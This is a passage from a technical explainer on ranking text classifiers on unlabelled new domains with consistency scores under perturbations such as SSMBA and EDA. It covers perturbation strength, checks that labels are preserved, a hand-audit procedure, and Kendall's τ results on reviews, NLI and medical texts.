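| SSMBA | 15% of tokens corrupted | 10 | 5 |
| EDA | 10% of tokens changed | 7 | 4 |
| Backtranslation | temperature 0.7 | not fixed | not fixed |
| Random replacement | 15% of tokens replaced | 10 | 5 |

Of the ten tokens that SSMBA selects in an average review, it masks eight, replaces one with a random token and leaves one unchanged. Because the settings are percentages, SSMBA selects up to 16 tokens in an average Kindle review, which has 104 tokens, but only up to 6 in an average clothing review, which has 39.

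Ng and colleagues say they based the maximum values on best practices in the papers that introduced the methods. This is easy to verify for EDA, for which Wei and Zou tried values of α from 0.05 to 0.5 and found that 0.1 worked well for all four operations. Replacing too many words with synonyms lowered the benefit, probably because the sentence became a different one. Swaps worked well up to 0.2 and less well from 0.3, where the word order is close to random. Deletion helped most at low values and did severe harm at high ones. Insertion was the least sensitive to α, perhaps because it keeps all the original words in order.

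For SSMBA, the 2023 setting of 15% is at best a compromise. In 2020, Ng and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each dataset and chose 40% to 50% for the Amazon reviews but only 10% for MultiNLI, so 15% is far below the tuned value for reviews and somewhat above it for NLI. They also remark that sentiment analysis needed less corruption than NLI, but their own list of settings contradicts this.

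Neither value necessarily suits a consistency score, because data augmentation and consistency scores have different requirements. Data augmentation can correct for a change of meaning by relabelling the altered text. Ng and colleagues did this for MultiNLI and for the convolutional networks on Amazon reviews, using the predictions of a classifier trained on the original data. A consistency score can't be corrected this way. A perturbation method can also work well for consistency scores but produce poor training data. Adding EDA versions to the training data lowered the convolutional networks' average accuracy on new Amazon categories by 1.6 percentage points, yet consistency scores based on EDA rank such networks almost as well as scores based on SSMBA do.

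A simple model shows why a score needs a moderate strength. Suppose each altered word has a 2% chance of upsetting classifier A and a 4% chance of upsetting classifier B, and that an upset classifier picks one of the five star ratings at random. If c words change and h is the chance per word, the classifier remains undisturbed with probability s = (1 − h)^c. It keeps its original answer with probability

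s + (1 − s)/5,

because a random pick is right back on the original answer one time in five. For a long review, this gives:

| Altered words | A keeps its answer (%) | B keeps its answer (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 12.2 |
| 30 | 63.6 | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 1.4 |

The two classifiers' scores differ most at intermediate numbers of altered words. With one altered word, both score near the maximum, and a small sample could easily be too noisy to detect a gap of 1.6 points. With 200 altered words, both perform at chance.

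Ng and colleagues make the same argument about very strong perturbations. If a perturbed text no longer has a definite label, they expect every classifier to predict nearly at random and so get the same score, however good it is. But classifiers need not predict at random when the input is gibberish. One might predict five stars every time and score near 1, while a more accurate one varies between three and four stars and scores lower. Perturbations that are too strong could therefore rank the classifiers wrongly, not just fail to distinguish them.

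### From 5% to 85% corruption

Ng and colleagues tested the effect of perturbation strength on the same 2,000 reviews of toys, and with the same kind of convolutional networks, as in their test of the number of versions. They ran SSMBA at strengths from 5% to 85% and computed Micro τ for each. Micro τ is Kendall's τ for all classifiers trained on other domains, ranked together on one new domain.

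As the corruption strength increased, the correlation rose, peaked and then fell, as the simple model would suggest. The fall was surprisingly gentle. At 85% corruption, Micro τ was still 0.416, so about 71% of classifier pairs were in the right order. At the standard 15%, the average over all ten Amazon categories was 0.689, or 84% of pairs.

Reviews with 85% of their tokens corrupted are still informative about a classifier, which seems surprising. Part of the explanation may be that SSMBA leaves more of the text in place than the figure suggests. Toy reviews average 50 tokens. At 85%, the program selects about 42 of them, masks 34, replaces 4 with random tokens and leaves 4 unchanged. With the 8 unselected tokens, the language model still has about 12 original tokens to work from. If these include "love" or "broke", the model will tend to fill the gaps with words that express the same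 opinion.

The 2020 experiments on training data also suggest this. In reviews of baby clothes, the benefit of SSMBA peaked at 45% corruption, and a small benefit remained even at 95%. But in NLI, heavy corruption made the classifiers worse than they were without augmentation. The test with toy reviews is therefore little help in choosing how heavily to corrupt sentence pairs, for which the useful range is probably narrower and lower.

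Someone without labels can't compute τ to find the strength at which it peaks, but can compare the scores of several classifiers at a few strengths. If all the scores are above 0.98, the perturbations are too weak to separate the classifiers. If all the scores are close to those expected from random guessing, the perturbations are too strong. Between these extremes, a wide spread of scores is encouraging but doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

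### Which sentence of an NLI pair to alter

For NLI, the program can alter the premise, the hypothesis or both. Altering only the premise keeps the statement to be judged the same, but it gives a perfect consistency score to a classifier that ignores the premise, such as one that predicts a contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not". Altering only the hypothesis gives a perfect score to a classifier that ignores the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also often short, which makes the perturbation strength hard to control. Ten percent of "The museum is open on Sundays" is 0.6 of a word, so the program must change either nothing or a sixth of the sentence.

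Altering both sentences avoids the blind spots, but either change can break the relation between them. If the program processes the sentences as one joined text rather than separately, EDA could swap a word from the premise with one from the hypothesis, and SSMBA would have the premise as context when it fills a gap in the hypothesis. That context helps if the gap is "The museum is open on ___", because the premise just before it contains "Sundays". But if the original hypothesis was "The museum is closed on Sundays" and the gap falls on "closed", the same context makes "open" more likely, which would turn the contradiction into an entailment.

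Ng and colleagues don't say whether they altered the premise, the hypothesis or both, or whether they joined the two, and neither does the 2020 paper on SSMBA. Anyone repeating their NLI experiments therefore has to choose. Any option allows a fair comparison of classifiers, but a line fitted to scores from one option is not valid for another, as with the number of versions.

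## Checking that a perturbation keeps the label

Any of these generators can change a text's correct label. A classifier that correctly changes its output to match then gets a lower consistency score.

### How a changed label distorts the score

Suppose a four-star review has ten perturbed copies, and two of them read like three-star reviews. A perfect classifier gives four stars to the original and eight copies, and three stars to the other two, so μ = 9/11, or 0.82. A classifier that ignores the altered words gives four stars to all eleven versions and scores 1, so μ ranks the worse classifier higher. The rule that accuracy on all the versions can't exceed μ also fails, because the perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1.

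Changed labels would do little harm if they lowered every classifier's score by the same amount, but they usually cost good classifiers more. Let q be the share of perturbed copies whose correct label has changed. Let v be the probability that a classifier repeats its original prediction on a copy with the same label, and w the probability that it does so on a copy with a new label. Its average agreement with its original predictions is

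(1 − q) × v + q × w.

Suppose classifier A has v = 0.96 and w = 0.10, and the less attentive classifier B has v = 0.92 and w = 0.40. If no labels change, A leads by 4 points. They tie when (1 − q) × 0.04 = q × 0.30, so q = 0.04/0.34, or about 12%. Above that, B ranks higher. If A's lead in v is only 1 point, the order reverses at about 3%. The tolerable share of changed labels therefore depends on how similar the classifiers are.

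### Reviews

An altered review has no author to say what its star rating should be, so in practice a perturbation keeps the label if a reader who finds the rating reasonable for the original text would find it equally reasonable for the altered text.

Changing one word seldom turns a five-star review into a one-star review, because most reviews express their opinion more than once. As a crude model, suppose that a review makes five remarks, each worth one to five stars, and that its rating is their average, rounded to a whole number. If all five remarks are worth five stars and a perturbation reduces one of them to one star, the average falls to 4.2 and the review loses only one star. The perturbation would have to reverse all five remarks to reduce the rating to one star. But a slight change can alter the rating when the average is close to the boundary between two ratings. For example,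 remarks worth 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 stars have an average of 3.6, which rounds to four. If one of the fours becomes a three, the average falls to 3.4 and the rating drops to three.

That boundary is vague even for unaltered text. "Works fine, a bit flimsy" could come with three stars or four, and μ counts a switch between them as a full disagreement. Perturbations are more likely to change the label of a short review than a long one, because a short review has fewer other remarks that support the original label when one is damaged. Since clothing reviews are much shorter on average than Kindle reviews, the same generator may change their labels more often.

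Intensifiers matter mainly near these boundaries, where replacing "slightly slippery" with "extremely slippery" can easily change the rating by a star. Changing a single negation word can shift the label further. If EDA deletes "not" from "The handle does not slip," a compliment becomes a complaint. A masked language model may fill the blank in "I would ___ buy this again" with either "definitely" or "never," since both are fluent.

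*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from adversarial attacks, which are programs that search for a small change to a text that will change a classifier's prediction. One attack changed a review's description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The classifier went from 84% confident that the review was negative to 99.8% confident that it was positive. This counts as a successful attack, but many readers would also find the new version more favourable.

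Sarcasm depends on a clash between the words and the facts. "Love how it snapped on day one" is a complaint, but if a program replaces "snapped" with "worked", the sentence becomes sincere praise. A large language model might instead state the complaint literally: "I was annoyed that it broke on the first day." This keeps the label, but the copy no longer tests whether the classifier understands sarcasm.

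### Sentence pairs

The label of an NLI pair is easier to break. To see why, treat each sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. Let P be the set for the premise and H the set for the hypothesis, and assume that P is not empty. The labels then correspond to three relations:

- Entailment: P ⊆ H. The hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is.
- Contradiction: P ∩ H = ∅. No situation makes both true.
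- Neutral: some situations in P are also in H, and others are not.

A more specific sentence is true in a smaller set of situations than a more general one. For example, "A woman is slicing carrots" is more specific than "A woman is slicing vegetables."

Entailment means that the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true, so the label still holds if the premise becomes more specific or the hypothesis more general. Contradiction means that no situation makes both sentences true, so the label still holds if either becomes more specific and is therefore true in fewer situations.

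A pair is neutral when at least one situation is in both P and H and at least one is in P but not in H. Making the premise more general enlarges P, which keeps both situations, so the pair stays neutral. Shrinking P may remove either of them. Enlarging H may make it cover all of P, which makes the pair an entailment, and shrinking H may remove everything it shared with P, which makes the pair a contradiction.

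The table starts from the premise "A woman is slicing carrots in the kitchen" and shows the label after each kind of change.

| Change | "The woman is cutting vegetables" (entailment) | "The kitchen is empty" (contradiction) | "The woman is making soup" (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific premise: "A woman is slicing carrots in the kitchen for the soup she is making" | entailment | contradiction | entailment |
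| More general premise: "A woman is handling food" | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| More specific hypothesis | "The woman is cutting vegetables with a new knife": neutral | "The kitchen is empty and dark": contradiction | "The woman is making soup without cutting anything": contradiction |
| More general hypothesis | "The woman is cutting something": entailment | "There are no children in the kitchen": neutral | "The woman is handling food": entailment |

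No kind of change in the table keeps all three labels. On a new domain the label is unknown, so a program can't pick a kind of change that keeps it.

Any perturbation that changes a sentence's meaning alters the label of some pair. When the premise's meaning changes, the set of situations in which it is true changes from P to P′. If P′ contains a situation outside P, the label changes when the hypothesis is the original premise, which entails itself but is not entailed by the altered premise. If P′ is only a smaller part of P, the label changes from neutral to entailment when the hypothesis is the altered premise. When the hypothesis's meaning changes instead, the label changes for a premise that describes a single situation in which one version of the hypothesis is true and the other false, because that premise entails one version and contradicts the other.

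A program that works word by word can't easily determine whether a replacement makes a sentence more specific or more general. Replacing "carrots" with "vegetables" makes "The woman is slicing carrots" more general. The same replacement makes "The woman is not slicing carrots" more specific, because the new sentence also rules out slicing onions. Negation has this effect because if A ⊆ B, the complement of B lies inside the complement of A. "Without" and "never" also reverse the direction. "Every" reverses it only for the noun that follows. In "Every dog barked," replacing "dog" with "animal" makes the sentence more specific, but replacing "barked" with "made a noise" makes it more general.

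Even the changes that the sets allow can alter the label people would choose, because human labels follow plausibility more than strict logic. Many people would say that "A bird is sitting on the fence" entails "The bird can fly," because they picture an ordinary bird. They would no longer say so if the premise became "A bird with a broken wing is sitting on the fence," although in strict logic making a premise more specific never removes an entailment. Contradictions often rest on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. "A woman is slicing carrots" and "A man is slicing carrots" can both be true, but a person who takes them to be about the same cook will label them a contradiction.

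### What human readers found

Much of the evidence on how readers judge altered texts comes from research on adversarial attacks.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples at random and asked ten people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid change. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

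The wording of the question affected the ratings, because people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The judges also disagreed a lot, and on average only about five of the ten picked the most popular answer. All the human ratings were for film and business reviews. They concern meaning, so they don't show how many labels changed.

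In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Each person labelled five original reviews and five altered by attacks, of which the study tested nine, and never saw two versions of the same review. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones.

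Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts into a different class, but this includes ordinary mistakes, which occurred on 11% of the originals too. To separate the two, let s be the share of altered reviews whose sentiment has really flipped, and assume that readers make as many mistakes as on the originals. Then

0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s = 0.719,

so s is about 22%. If the attacks instead made some reviews so ambiguous that readers had to guess, about 44% of the reviews would have to be ambiguous to explain the same drop. The truth is probably a mixture of the two.

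Three of the attacks choose new words with a masked language model, as SSMBA does, and readers labelled only 55%, 55% and 71% of their texts correctly. For the other six attacks, the figure ranged from 64% to 88%. TextFooler reached 86%, which is not significantly different from the figure for the original reviews, even though the judges in the study by Morris and colleagues doubted that it preserved the meaning. A positive or negative label can evidently survive a considerable change in meaning. A five-point rating is less likely to survive such a change, and an NLI label is much less likely to.

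Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words altered (up to 40%) and how often readers chose the correct label. One reason may be that an attack that alters few words succeeds only if it changes an important one. Random perturbations should still be less likely to change an important word when they alter fewer words.

The main evidence for NLI comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of altered texts for several language tasks, including sentiment analysis and MultiNLI. Five people labelled each altered text, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label. Their filters removed an average of 86% of the successful attacks for sentiment analysis and 93% for MultiNLI.

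Across the tasks, automatic filters first removed 60–80% of the perturbed texts, because the change failed to fool other classifiers or altered more than 15% of the words. Of the texts that people then checked, 30–40% failed because too few annotators agreed, and 20–30% because the majority chose a new label. These figures don't show that nine out of ten perturbations change the label, though the paper's abstract can be read that way.

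Even the failures to agree are not all due to the attacks. In MultiNLI, individual labels match the majority 88.7% of the time. If five annotators each pick the majority label independently with this probability, the chance that at least four do so is

0.887⁵ + 5 × 0.887⁴ × 0.113 ≈ 0.90.

About one unaltered pair in ten would therefore fail the same test.

Before the human filtering, annotators agreed much more on MultiNLI pairs with deliberate typos than on pairs altered by other attacks. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 if everyone agrees, was 0.53 for typos and between 0.24 and 0.39 for the rest. Misspelling a word is less likely to change its meaning than replacing it with another word.

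All these studies examined texts that an attack had selected because they fooled a classifier, and this selection favours invalid examples. Suppose that 5% of random perturbations change the correct label, and that a good classifier changes its prediction on 90% of those but on only 3% of the others. The share of invalid texts among those that change the prediction is then

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 61%.

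An attack would report mostly invalid examples, even though 95% of the perturbations were valid. Wang and colleagues selected even more strongly, keeping only changes that fooled several classifiers. A consistency score uses every perturbed copy, whether or not the prediction changes, so the share of invalid copies can be much lower than in these studies. A lower share isn't guaranteed, because SSMBA and random replacement, unlike many attacks, don't check the meaning of the new words.

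Paraphrases by large language models need a separate check, because they change whole sentences instead of a few words. Results for word swaps are a poor substitute for this check, since a paraphrase is less likely to contain an absurd synonym but may soften a complaint or replace "most" with "all" and still read fluently. In their 2025 survey, Novikova and colleagues find that most studies of language models' consistency rely on automatic measures alone, and they recommend human evaluation to establish a baseline.

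### Automatic checks

People can't read every perturbed text, so a program that discards those whose label has changed would be useful. A grammar checker is a poor choice because a perturbation can change a text's meaning and leave it grammatical, as when "The museum is open on Sundays" becomes "The museum is closed on Sundays." *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared several attacks on reviews and found that SememePSO was the least likely to add grammatical errors, which it did in 22% of cases. Yet in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the correct label to only 64% of the texts from this attack.

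**Embedding similarity.** An embedding represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, a vector, so that similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose minimum similarities of 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. TextFooler had required only 0.5 for words. With the stricter limits and a grammar checker, TextFooler's average ratings for preserving meaning on the three review datasets rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18.

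The word limit had the largest effect. The stricter attack succeeded on 14% of the MultiNLI texts. Its success rate rose to 83% without the word limit, 44% without the sentence limit, and 15% without the grammar checker. These figures show how many candidates each check blocks, but not how many of the blocked candidates were invalid. Morris and colleagues collected no human ratings for NLI, so it is uncertain whether the same limits are strict enough for that task.

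Similarity is a weak test for NLI because a small difference in wording, such as that between "The museum is open on Sundays" and "The museum is open on Fridays", can decide the label. In a long review, altering one word may barely change the vector of the whole text, even if that word is "not". Ordinary word embeddings also tend to place opposites such as "sharp" and "blunt" close together, since they occur in similar contexts. Both attacks that Morris and colleagues studied therefore use embeddings with an extra training step that pushes opposites apart. A very strict similarity limit has the drawback of leaving only the mildest perturbations, on which most classifiers score close to 1.

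**Mutual entailment.** Two sentences have the same meaning if each entails the other. In terms of sets, if X ⊆ X′ and X′ ⊆ X, then X = X′, which is what a safe NLI perturbation requires. An NLI model can test entailment in both directions.

Arakelyan (2024), in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, used this test on hypotheses that a large language model had reworded. He kept a rewording only if the NLI model under study predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. He then checked whether the model's prediction for the premise changed when the rewording replaced the original. Filtering with the model's own predictions makes sense here because a model is inconsistent if it treats two hypotheses as equivalent but labels them differently. Arakelyan also had people evaluate the rewordings.

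The same procedure is circular when used to compare classifiers, because each classifier's own predictions would determine which texts it is tested on. A classifier that predicts entailment for every pair would accept every rewording, including those that change the label, and then receive a perfect consistency score. A stricter classifier would discard many rewordings and so be tested on a different set of texts.

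The remedy is to filter the perturbed texts with one NLI model from outside the pool and give all the classifiers the same filtered texts. Suppose 20% of the perturbed texts have a changed meaning, and the outside model accepts 10% of those and 95% of the rest. The share of changed texts then falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%. But the outside model may be less accurate on the new domain. If it was trained on the same data as the pool, it may also miss the same changes in meaning as the classifiers. Those texts then pass the filter and raise the consistency scores of classifiers that miss the changes.

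Requiring mutual entailment is not circular for sentiment analysis, but it is too strict. "The handle gets slippery when wet" and "The blade gets rusty when wet" suggest about the same rating, but neither entails the other. The requirement would therefore throw out many useful SSMBA versions.

**Entropy difference.** Ng and colleagues suggest checking a type of perturbation by how it changes the classifier's uncertainty, measured by entropy. Entropy here is the sum used earlier for the shares, with its sign reversed and the shares replaced by the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels. It is 0 if the classifier is certain and largest if all labels are equally likely. If a perturbation destroys the information that determines the label, the classifier should become less certain, so the entropy should be higher for altered inputs than for the originals.

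They tested this on images, using networks trained to read house numbers in street photographs and then applied to two sets of handwritten digits. For each kind of alteration, they compared the average increase in entropy with how well the consistency score ranked the networks. The score worked about equally well for most alterations that increased entropy by up to around 0.1, but failed for those that increased it more. These were erasing patches of the image, and flipping and cropping it, both of which can make a digit unreadable.

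The limit of 0.1 comes from experiments with ten digit classes and one type of network, and Ng and colleagues didn't test it on text. With natural logarithms, the maximum entropy is 2.30 for ten labels, 1.61 for five (star ratings) and 1.10 for three (NLI), so an increase of 0.1 is a larger share of the maximum when there are fewer labels.

A more basic limitation is that the test can detect a label that has become unclear but misses one that has changed into another clear label, which is the more worrying error for NLI. Suppose a classifier gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If a perturbation makes the label unclear and the probabilities become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the entropy rises from 0.39 to 1.09. If the perturbation instead replaces "open" with "closed" and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the entropy stays at 0.39.

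### A small audit by hand

None of these checks can replace reading some of the perturbed texts. An audit of 200 texts is enough to detect a serious problem:

1. Draw 200 original texts at random from the new domain, and choose one perturbed copy of each at random.
2. Have a reader choose a label for the original, then look at the altered text beside it and decide whether the same label is still correct. The reader shouldn't see any classifier's predictions.
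3. Have a second reader do the same independently, and let a third settle the disagreements.
4. Count the copies whose label has changed or become impossible to decide.

As with the score itself, checking one perturbed copy of each of 200 texts provides more information than checking ten copies of each of 20, because if one copy of a sarcastic or ambiguous review fails, the others are likely to fail too. At half a minute per text, each of the first two readers needs less than two hours.

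If p is the share of the n copies that fail, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), it gives sensible results when few or no copies fail. The table shows the interval if 10% of the copies fail.

| Copies checked | Copies that fail | 95% interval (%) |
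|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.3 to 21.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 to 17.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6 to 14.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4 to 13.3 |

If none of 200 audited copies has a new label, the interval for the share of copies with new labels is 0 to 1.9%. In the example of classifiers A and B, the ranking reverses when that share is about 12%. If 20 of the 200 copies have new labels, the interval includes 12%, so a reversal is still possible. The user could then lower the perturbation strength or switch to another generator, and audit a fresh sample.

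Readers who see the two versions side by side may answer "the same" too quickly. Giving the versions to different people, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, avoids this, but one then has to subtract the rate at which people disagree about the same text. Suppose that two people label the same original differently 12% of the time, and an original and its altered copy differently 22% of the time, an excess of 10 points. If each figure comes from its own sample of 200 texts, the 95% interval for the excess runs from about 3 to 17 points. That interval is almost 15 points wide, compared with about 8 points for the side-by-side comparison with 20 failures out of 200.

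For NLI, it helps to count the failures separately for each label the readers gave the originals. If most failures are entailments that have become neutral, the generator is probably changing details such as days, numbers or places, and the user can tell it not to change those words.

Ng and colleagues advise users to verify their estimates with a labelled test set. The audit provides a small one, because the readers have also labelled the 200 originals. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, an accuracy estimate from these labels has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

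## Ranking classifiers on a new domain

Even when the perturbations pass an audit, the score is useful only if classifiers with higher scores are also more accurate. Ng and colleagues trained 3,759 text classifiers with different settings, scored them on domains they were not trained on, and compared their ranking by score with their ranking by true accuracy.

### The classifiers

Each classifier is either a convolutional network or a RoBERTa model. The convolutional networks start from random weights and learn only from one training domain. The RoBERTa classifiers start from the pretrained base version of RoBERTa, with a small new network on top that turns its output into a label. Ng and colleagues tried every combination of the settings below, separately for each training domain.

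| Setting | Convolutional, reviews | Convolutional, NLI | RoBERTa, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 | 32, 64, 128 | 8, 16, 32 |
| Depth | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | fixed |
| Width | 128, 256, 512 | 128, 256, 512 | fixed |
| Dropout | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 | 0 | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 |
| Randomised labels | none | 0, 20%, 40% | 0, 20%, 40% |
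| Combinations × training domains | 243 × 10 = 2,430 | 162 × 5 = 810 | 54 × 10 = 540 (reviews), 54 × 5 = 270 (NLI) |
| Classifiers kept | 2,418 | 796 | 332 (reviews), 213 (NLI) |

Batch size is the number of training texts a classifier processes between updates. Depth is the number of convolutional layers, and width is the number of patterns each layer can detect. Dropout switches off a random share of the network during training, and weight decay pulls its parameters toward zero. Both make it harder for the network to fit accidental details of the training texts.

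Randomising labels means replacing a share of the training labels with labels drawn at random. Some of the new labels match the originals, so replacing 40% makes about 32% of the star ratings and 27% of the NLI labels wrong.

Training stopped when a classifier's cross-entropy loss fell to a fixed threshold. This loss is the average of −ln p over the training texts, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the training label. The threshold was 0.04 for convolutional networks on reviews, 0.05 for RoBERTa on reviews, and 0.03 for both on NLI. Classifiers usually reached it at a training accuracy of about 99%. Without a common threshold, classifiers that learned slowly might be both less consistent and less accurate because their training ended too soon.

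Ng and colleagues discarded every classifier that did not reach the limit in the time allowed. This removed 12 of the 2,430 convolutional networks for reviews, but 208 of the 540 RoBERTa classifiers. Little can therefore be learned from the results about settings that make RoBERTa slow to fit its training data.

### Macro τ and Micro τ

Ng and colleagues computed the consistency score for every remaining classifier on every new domain, using ten perturbed copies of each text, and then calculated Kendall's τ in two ways.

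Macro τ compares only classifiers trained on the same domain. For example, it ranks the roughly 240 convolutional networks trained on books by their scores on tool reviews. Each pair of training and new domains has its own τ, and Macro τ is the average over all 90 pairs for reviews, or all 45 for NLI.

For each new domain, micro τ is calculated on a single ranking of all the classifiers trained on other domains, and the results are averaged over the ten new domains in each task. When the new domain is tool reviews, the ranking contains about 2,180 convolutional networks trained on nine other product categories. In about eight in nine of the pairs compared for reviews, the two classifiers were trained on different domains.

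A shop that has trained several classifiers on its book reviews should look at Macro τ. Micro τ is more relevant if the shop is choosing among ready-made classifiers trained on different kinds of review.

### Reviews and sentence pairs

The table gives Micro τ for each task, architecture and generator.

| Generator | Reviews, convolutional | Reviews, RoBERTa | NLI, convolutional | NLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
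| SSMBA | 0.689 | 0.829 | 0.534 | 0.730 |
| EDA | 0.649 | 0.810 | 0.511 | 0.757 |
| Backtranslation | 0.501 | 0.801 | 0.449 | 0.740 |
| Random replacement | 0.554 | 0.816 | 0.428 | 0.647 |

On reviews, SSMBA gave the best ranking for both architectures, ordering about 91% of RoBERTa pairs and 84% of convolutional pairs correctly. The choice of generator mattered a lot for the convolutional networks but hardly at all for RoBERTa, where random replacement came second. Someone ranking RoBERTa classifiers on ordinary product reviews could apparently use random replacement instead of a language model.

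Results vary somewhat between product categories. With EDA, Micro τ for RoBERTa was 0.731 on Kindle reviews and 0.739 on book reviews, but at least 0.793 on each of the other eight categories. With SSMBA, τ for RoBERTa across the 90 combinations used to compute Macro τ ranged from 0.695 for classifiers trained on toys and tested on films to 0.931 for two combinations. One of these two is the shop's case, training on books and testing on tools, where the score ordered more than 96% of pairs correctly.

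On NLI, SSMBA gave the highest Micro τ for convolutional networks and EDA gave the highest for RoBERTa, but the order of the generators is uncertain because the paper's appendix conflicts with these results. The appendix lists Micro τ for each genre, and these values should average to the ones above. For RoBERTa, they do with SSMBA, but they average 0.573 instead of 0.757 with EDA, 0.682 instead of 0.740 with backtranslation, and 0.450 instead of 0.647 with random replacement. The genre values for backtranslation and random replacement are also identical for the two architectures, which looks like a copying error. If the appendix is correct for EDA but not for backtranslation, backtranslation gave the highest value for RoBERTa, 0.740. SSMBA gave the highest only if the appendix is correct for both. For the convolutional networks, the appendix's SSMBA and EDA values agree with the main results,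 but those for the other two generators don't.

The published τ values for convolutional networks on reviews probably describe a smaller pool of networks than the one used in 2023. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022), reported exactly the same values for 1,613 networks. The 2023 pool has 2,418 because it includes a third dropout setting, and adding 805 networks would almost certainly change the third decimal. The 2023 appendix gives slightly higher values for SSMBA and EDA on individual product categories, with averages of 0.719 and 0.686. Correcting the published values, if needed, would not change which generator is best.

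Macro τ is close to Micro τ in most cases. The next table compares Macro τ with the τ that Ng and colleagues found on each classifier's own training domain, using texts outside its training data. Each cell lists Macro τ first and the training-domain τ second.

| Generator | Reviews, convolutional | Reviews, RoBERTa | NLI, convolutional | NLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 0.677 / 0.629 | 0.832 / 0.838 | 0.570 / 0.704 | 0.750 / 0.771 |
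| EDA | 0.664 / 0.611 | 0.830 / 0.830 | 0.581 / 0.709 | 0.789 / 0.799 |
| Backtranslation | 0.592 / 0.538 | 0.813 / 0.801 | 0.470 / 0.584 | 0.759 / 0.778 |
| Random replacement | 0.544 / 0.439 | 0.821 / 0.822 | 0.452 / 0.570 | 0.688 / 0.710 |

For RoBERTa, moving to a new domain barely weakened the ranking. Convolutional networks for reviews were easier to rank on new domains than on their original domain. Only the ranking of convolutional networks for NLI clearly worsened, by more than 0.1 with every generator.

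### Why the values differ between tasks and architectures

Ng and colleagues suggest that τ is lower on NLI because perturbations change the label of a sentence pair more easily than that of a review. The results only partly support this plausible explanation. Convolutional networks on their own domain had a higher τ on NLI than on reviews with all four generators, although perturbations are just as likely to change NLI labels there as on new domains. Backtranslation should also have had an advantage on NLI because it preserves the overall meaning well, but it ranked the convolutional networks less accurately than EDA and SSMBA did. In the 2022 version, Ng and colleagues suggested instead that the set of natural sentence pairs is more complex and harder to learn than the set of natural single texts, but they tested neither explanation.

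They also hypothesize that RoBERTa classifiers are easier to rank because of their pretraining. Pretraining on a large body of text may make RoBERTa more likely to treat texts with the same meaning alike, whereas a convolutional network has to learn this from one training domain. The advantage is about as large with EDA, which uses no language model, as with SSMBA, which uses a RoBERTa model to fill gaps in the text. SSMBA's use of RoBERTa therefore probably doesn't explain the advantage.

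On reviews, the comparison between the architectures is confounded because the RoBERTa pool includes classifiers trained on randomised labels and the convolutional pool doesn't. On NLI, both pools include such classifiers and RoBERTa still leads by about 0.2 with SSMBA, so randomised labels can't explain its whole advantage there.

### Medical texts

Amazon categories and MultiNLI genres differ only moderately from one another. To test the score on more distant domains, Ng and colleagues ran all the sentiment classifiers on reviews of medicines from the website Drugs.com, and all the NLI classifiers on MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on clinical notes and patient histories. Both contain medical language that is absent from the training domains. These are the Micro τ values:

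| Generator | Drugs.com, convolutional | Drugs.com, RoBERTa | MedNLI, convolutional | MedNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 0.566 | 0.816 | 0.080 | 0.463 |
| EDA | 0.567 | 0.715 | 0.110 | 0.540 |
| Backtranslation | 0.470 | 0.766 | 0.247 | 0.527 |
| Random replacement | 0.373 | 0.776 | 0.102 | 0.012 |

On the medicine reviews, SSMBA ranked the RoBERTa classifiers almost as well as on Amazon reviews. Ranking accuracy fell more for the convolutional networks, but SSMBA and EDA still put 78% of their pairs in the right order. People presumably praise and criticize medicines in much the same words as other products, even though some topics, such as side effects, are new.

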